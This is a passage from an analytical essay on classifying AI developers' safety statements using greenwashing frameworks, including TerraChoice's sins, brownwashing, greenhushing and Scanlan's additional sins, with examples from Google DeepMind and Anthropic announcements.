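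The most encouraging result comes from a study of AI washing, Wen and Guo's *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026). Six experts, including two former enforcement officers, reviewed 8,000 sets of disclosures by Chinese listed companies, with inter-rater agreement of 0.81 (kappa). Their labels also identified 91.3 per cent of the cases in which the Chinese regulator had confirmed a violation.

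Classifications of AI safety statements are likely to be less consistent, for two reasons. The experts were judging whether companies exaggerated their use of AI, which leaves traces such as patents, job advertisements and spending. Most of their cases were also selected because the companies talked about AI unusually often and invested unusually little in it, so many were probably clear-cut.

No published study seems to have measured how well independent coders agree when sorting developers' safety statements into greenwashing categories. Wilfley and colleagues studied OpenAI's language by counting words, which needs much less judgement. A first study could follow the design of *Exploring the reliability of social and environmental disclosures content analysis*, in which three coders worked through 49 annual reports in five rounds. Repeated rounds would show whether agreement improved with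 practice or whether the problem lay in the categories.

### One statement with several faults

In December 2025 Google DeepMind called Gemini 3 its "most intelligent and secure model to date" in a sentence that also named three outside testers. On its own, this statement fits at least three of TerraChoice's sins:

- It is vague, because it does not specify what the model is secure against.
- It may have a hidden trade-off, because a model that resists hackers could still help someone build a weapon.
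- It may be a case of the lesser of two evils, because it compares the model only with Google's earlier ones.

Because of the testers, a coder might also consider false labels.

If coders can give each claim only one label, two coders who both see vagueness and a hidden trade-off in the same claim may choose different labels, and the study would record a disagreement. This is a serious weakness for long or broad claims. It would also affect any attempt to repeat TerraChoice's first survey, which apparently gave each claim one label.

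If the coders may use several labels, they answer seven questions, one for each sin. If one coder ticks all three sins in the list and the other ticks only the first two, they agree on six of the seven answers, which is a fairer description of how they read the sentence. But four of those six are sins that neither coder ticked, so the raw percentage overstates their agreement. Calculating kappa separately for each sin, over many statements, corrects for this.

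Allowing several labels per statement can also make the totals misleading, because one short sentence can add three faults to Google's total while a plainly false sentence from another company might add only one. A study should therefore publish the number of faulty statements as well as the number of faults.

A single label can still work if the study has a rule for which category takes priority. One sensible rule is to check for vagueness first, because coders can't look for evidence or omissions until they know what a claim means. Both coders would then have labelled Google's statement as vague. The rule would make their labels more consistent, but the labels would not record the statement's other two faults.

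### No agreed measure of safety

A commenter on Vaintrob's post objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. There is also no agreed measure of how safe an AI system is.

Greenwashing is easier to identify when there is a good measure of a company's actual performance. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) estimated American electricity companies' greenhouse gas emissions and compared the changes with the reductions the companies had reported to a voluntary government programme. Earlier work by Kim and Lyon had found that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose. Anyone who accepted the estimates could calculate the gap by subtraction. There is no similar way to calculate the gap between a model's advertised and actual safety.

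One reply is that emissions are unusually easy to measure, and that greenwashing research has managed without an agreed measure of "green". Lublóy and colleagues point out that agencies rating companies' environmental, social and governance performance often disagree, mostly because they have no consensus on what to include or how to measure it. This reply is only partly convincing, because environmental researchers do agree on how to count many of the components, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI developers have precise scores for many tests, but some of those scores mainly reflect a model's general capability.

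A better reply is that most of the seven sins do not depend on how safe the model is overall.

| Sin | What the classifier has to find out | Is a measure of overall safety necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | Whether the developer has published evidence for the claim | No |
| Vagueness | Whether readers can tell what would make the claim true | No |
| False labels | Whether the outside body did the work and reached that conclusion | No |
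| Irrelevance | Whether competitors could say the same | No |
| Fibbing | Whether the claim is false | Only for broad claims, such as "this model is safe" |
| Hidden trade-off | Which hazards the claim omits, and whether they matter more | Not to name the omission, but it would help in ranking the hazards |
| Lesser of two evils | Whether the whole category does more harm than good | Yes, and a measure of the benefits as well |

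For example, a reader who cannot find the test behind a refusal rate has shown that the claim lacks proof, whatever the true rate is. Two people who search the same documents should nearly always agree. The reply is weaker for vagueness, because although a reader can call a statement vague without measuring safety, the alpha of 0.17 suggests that people may still disagree about it.

The categories can still be used despite this objection, but it limits what most of the labels can mean. A critic can show that Google did not explain "secure" without showing that Gemini 3 was insecure. The objection is stronger against judgements about whole companies, such as Delmas and Burbano's division into good and poor performers, because someone has to choose the measure and the threshold.

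### Promises, forecasts and honest mistakes

TerraChoice's sins cover vague promises, but not clear promises that a company later breaks or withdraws before they come due. Greenwashing researchers have sometimes dealt with this by classifying commitments separately. Calamai and colleagues describe one team that calculated a "Cheap Talk Index", the share of a company's climate commitments that are not specific. A similar index for AI could count how many of a developer's safety commitments lack a deadline or a definite trigger. It would need clearer rules than the original, whose coders had the alpha of 0.17.

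Forecasts are even harder to classify. Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance of catastrophe would not be refuted if no catastrophe happened, since it implies a roughly 75 per cent chance of that. A reader can examine his reasons or check whether his other forecasts come true about as often as he expects. Neither check fits TerraChoice's list well, although a company that presented a guess as a measurement could be accused of having no proof.

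Honest mistakes, such as the quotation that Anthropic wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, count as fibbing, although the word suggests a lie. Bernini and colleagues avoid this problem by treating intention and type as separate dimensions of greenwashing.

The date and wording of a claim also matter. Suppose a developer writes in March that its testers found no way around a model's safeguards, and a student finds one in June. The statement about the testers is still true. If the developer had written that there was no way around the safeguards, the claim would have been false from the start and would count as fibbing, even if everyone at the company believed it. An update can also make a true claim false, so a classifier should note the date of the claim and the date of the evidence against it.

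### Saying too little

All seven sins make something look better than it is. Companies can also understate what they have done, which Kim and Lyon call brownwashing. Many of the electricity companies in their study reported smaller reductions than they had achieved.

The proposed explanation is that companies speak to audiences with different interests. A growing company needs permits for new plants, so it has a reason to impress regulators. A company with low profits in a deregulated market has a reason to play down its environmental work, because shareholders may suspect it of wasting their money. The results supported both ideas, and outside scrutiny weakened both effects.

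A company is greenhushing when it deliberately withholds information about its good environmental work. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* examined 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022. Companies that did more environmental and social work internally also communicated more about it, up to a point. Beyond that point, the most active companies communicated less.

The study explains this with a model in which publicity attracts scrutiny, and even a well-run company sometimes fails that scrutiny. To use invented numbers, a well-run company might pass 80 per cent of the time and a badly run one 40 per cent.

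| Investors' belief that the company is well run | After it passes | After it fails | Average gain for a well-run company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 13% | About 9 points |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | Less than 1 point |

A company that investors already trust has little to gain from more publicity, and publicity costs money, so it may prefer to stay quiet. The observed pattern fits this account but does not prove that the companies were silent on purpose.

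An AI developer that understates a model's hacking ability makes the model look safer, so this is ordinary safetywashing. The counterpart of brownwashing is understating safety work. A developer might do this because customers associate safeguards with annoying refusals, or to withhold details that would help an attacker. The second reason can be a good one, so not disclosing a safeguard is not always a fault.

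Classifying claims as misleading can encourage companies to stay silent. According to Trellis, some observers fear that accusations based on the 28-question framework will push more companies towards greenhushing. Similarly, if critics found fault with every system card, AI companies would gain nothing from candour and could start publishing only what the law required.

### Warnings that advertise

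Some statements make a product sound both dangerous and impressive. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic warned of the risks of Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, for defensive work.

A sceptic could read the announcement as marketing. Calling a model too dangerous for the public suggests that it is very capable, and holding it back makes the company look responsible. The warning may also excite investors more than a boast would. Arthur Mensch has made a related accusation, that large companies exaggerate fears about AI when they lobby.

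Anthropic's reasons for limiting the release make sense even without a publicity motive. If a model can find serious security flaws, letting defenders use it first is a sensible precaution. Limiting access also means turning away paying customers, but it can create demand too, so the lost sales are only weak evidence of sincerity. A company may also both believe its warning and welcome the publicity.

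It helps to assess the announcement's claims separately. The claim that the model can find serious flaws is about capability, and the selected organisations can test it on their own software. If Anthropic had exaggerated it, the fault would be overstated capability in Elsayed's typology of AI washing. The claim that the restriction protects the public is about conduct, and outsiders can look at who received access and whether the limits lasted as long as the danger did. The announcement also implies that Anthropic is a responsible company, which depends on its wider record. If all three claims hold up, the announcement isn't misleading, even if it is excellent advertising.

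An exaggerated warning fits TerraChoice's list only as "fibbing", or as "no proof" if the developer offers no evidence. It does not fit well in Delmas and Burbano's table either, because the table has no row for negative communication.

### Scanlan's additional sins

The sociologist Stephen Scanlan, one of Hill's co-authors, extended TerraChoice's list in a 2017 study of how the oil and gas industry promoted fracking, a way of extracting fuel by fracturing rock. He added six sins: false hopes, fearmongering, broken promises, injustice, hazardous consequences, and profits over people and the environment. Several sound as if they cover what the original list lacks.

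**Broken promises** is the most useful category for AI. In Scanlan's study, it referred to communities that expected prosperity from fracking and were left with lasting damage. It would suit a developer that broke a safety promise that was still in force. But it applies only after a promise has been broken, so it cannot help anyone judge a new one, and coders would need a separate rule for promises that a company openly withdraws.

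**Fearmongering** means making people insecure about what will happen if they do not accept an industry's practice. The announcement about Mythos Preview is a poor match because Anthropic was warning people about its own product. A closer match would be a developer's claim that a hostile country will dominate the world unless lawmakers leave AI companies alone. Even then, the label is fair only if the developer has exaggerated the threat, since an accurate warning can be just as frightening. Coders who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the label.

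**False hopes** could cover some forecasts, such as a confident prediction that researchers will soon know how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Scanlan used the term for a belief he rejected, that fracking could be part of an environmentally sound future. Coders would need to be similarly confident in rejecting a developer's forecast, and they seldom have the evidence for that with AI.

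The other three sins concern who is harmed and who profits. They may identify the most serious wrongs, but they describe an industry's conduct and its effects more than they describe any particular statement. Two coders would have to agree on whether AI companies treat people justly before they could agree on whether one of these labels applies. None of the six sins covers an honest mistake or a company that understates its safety work.
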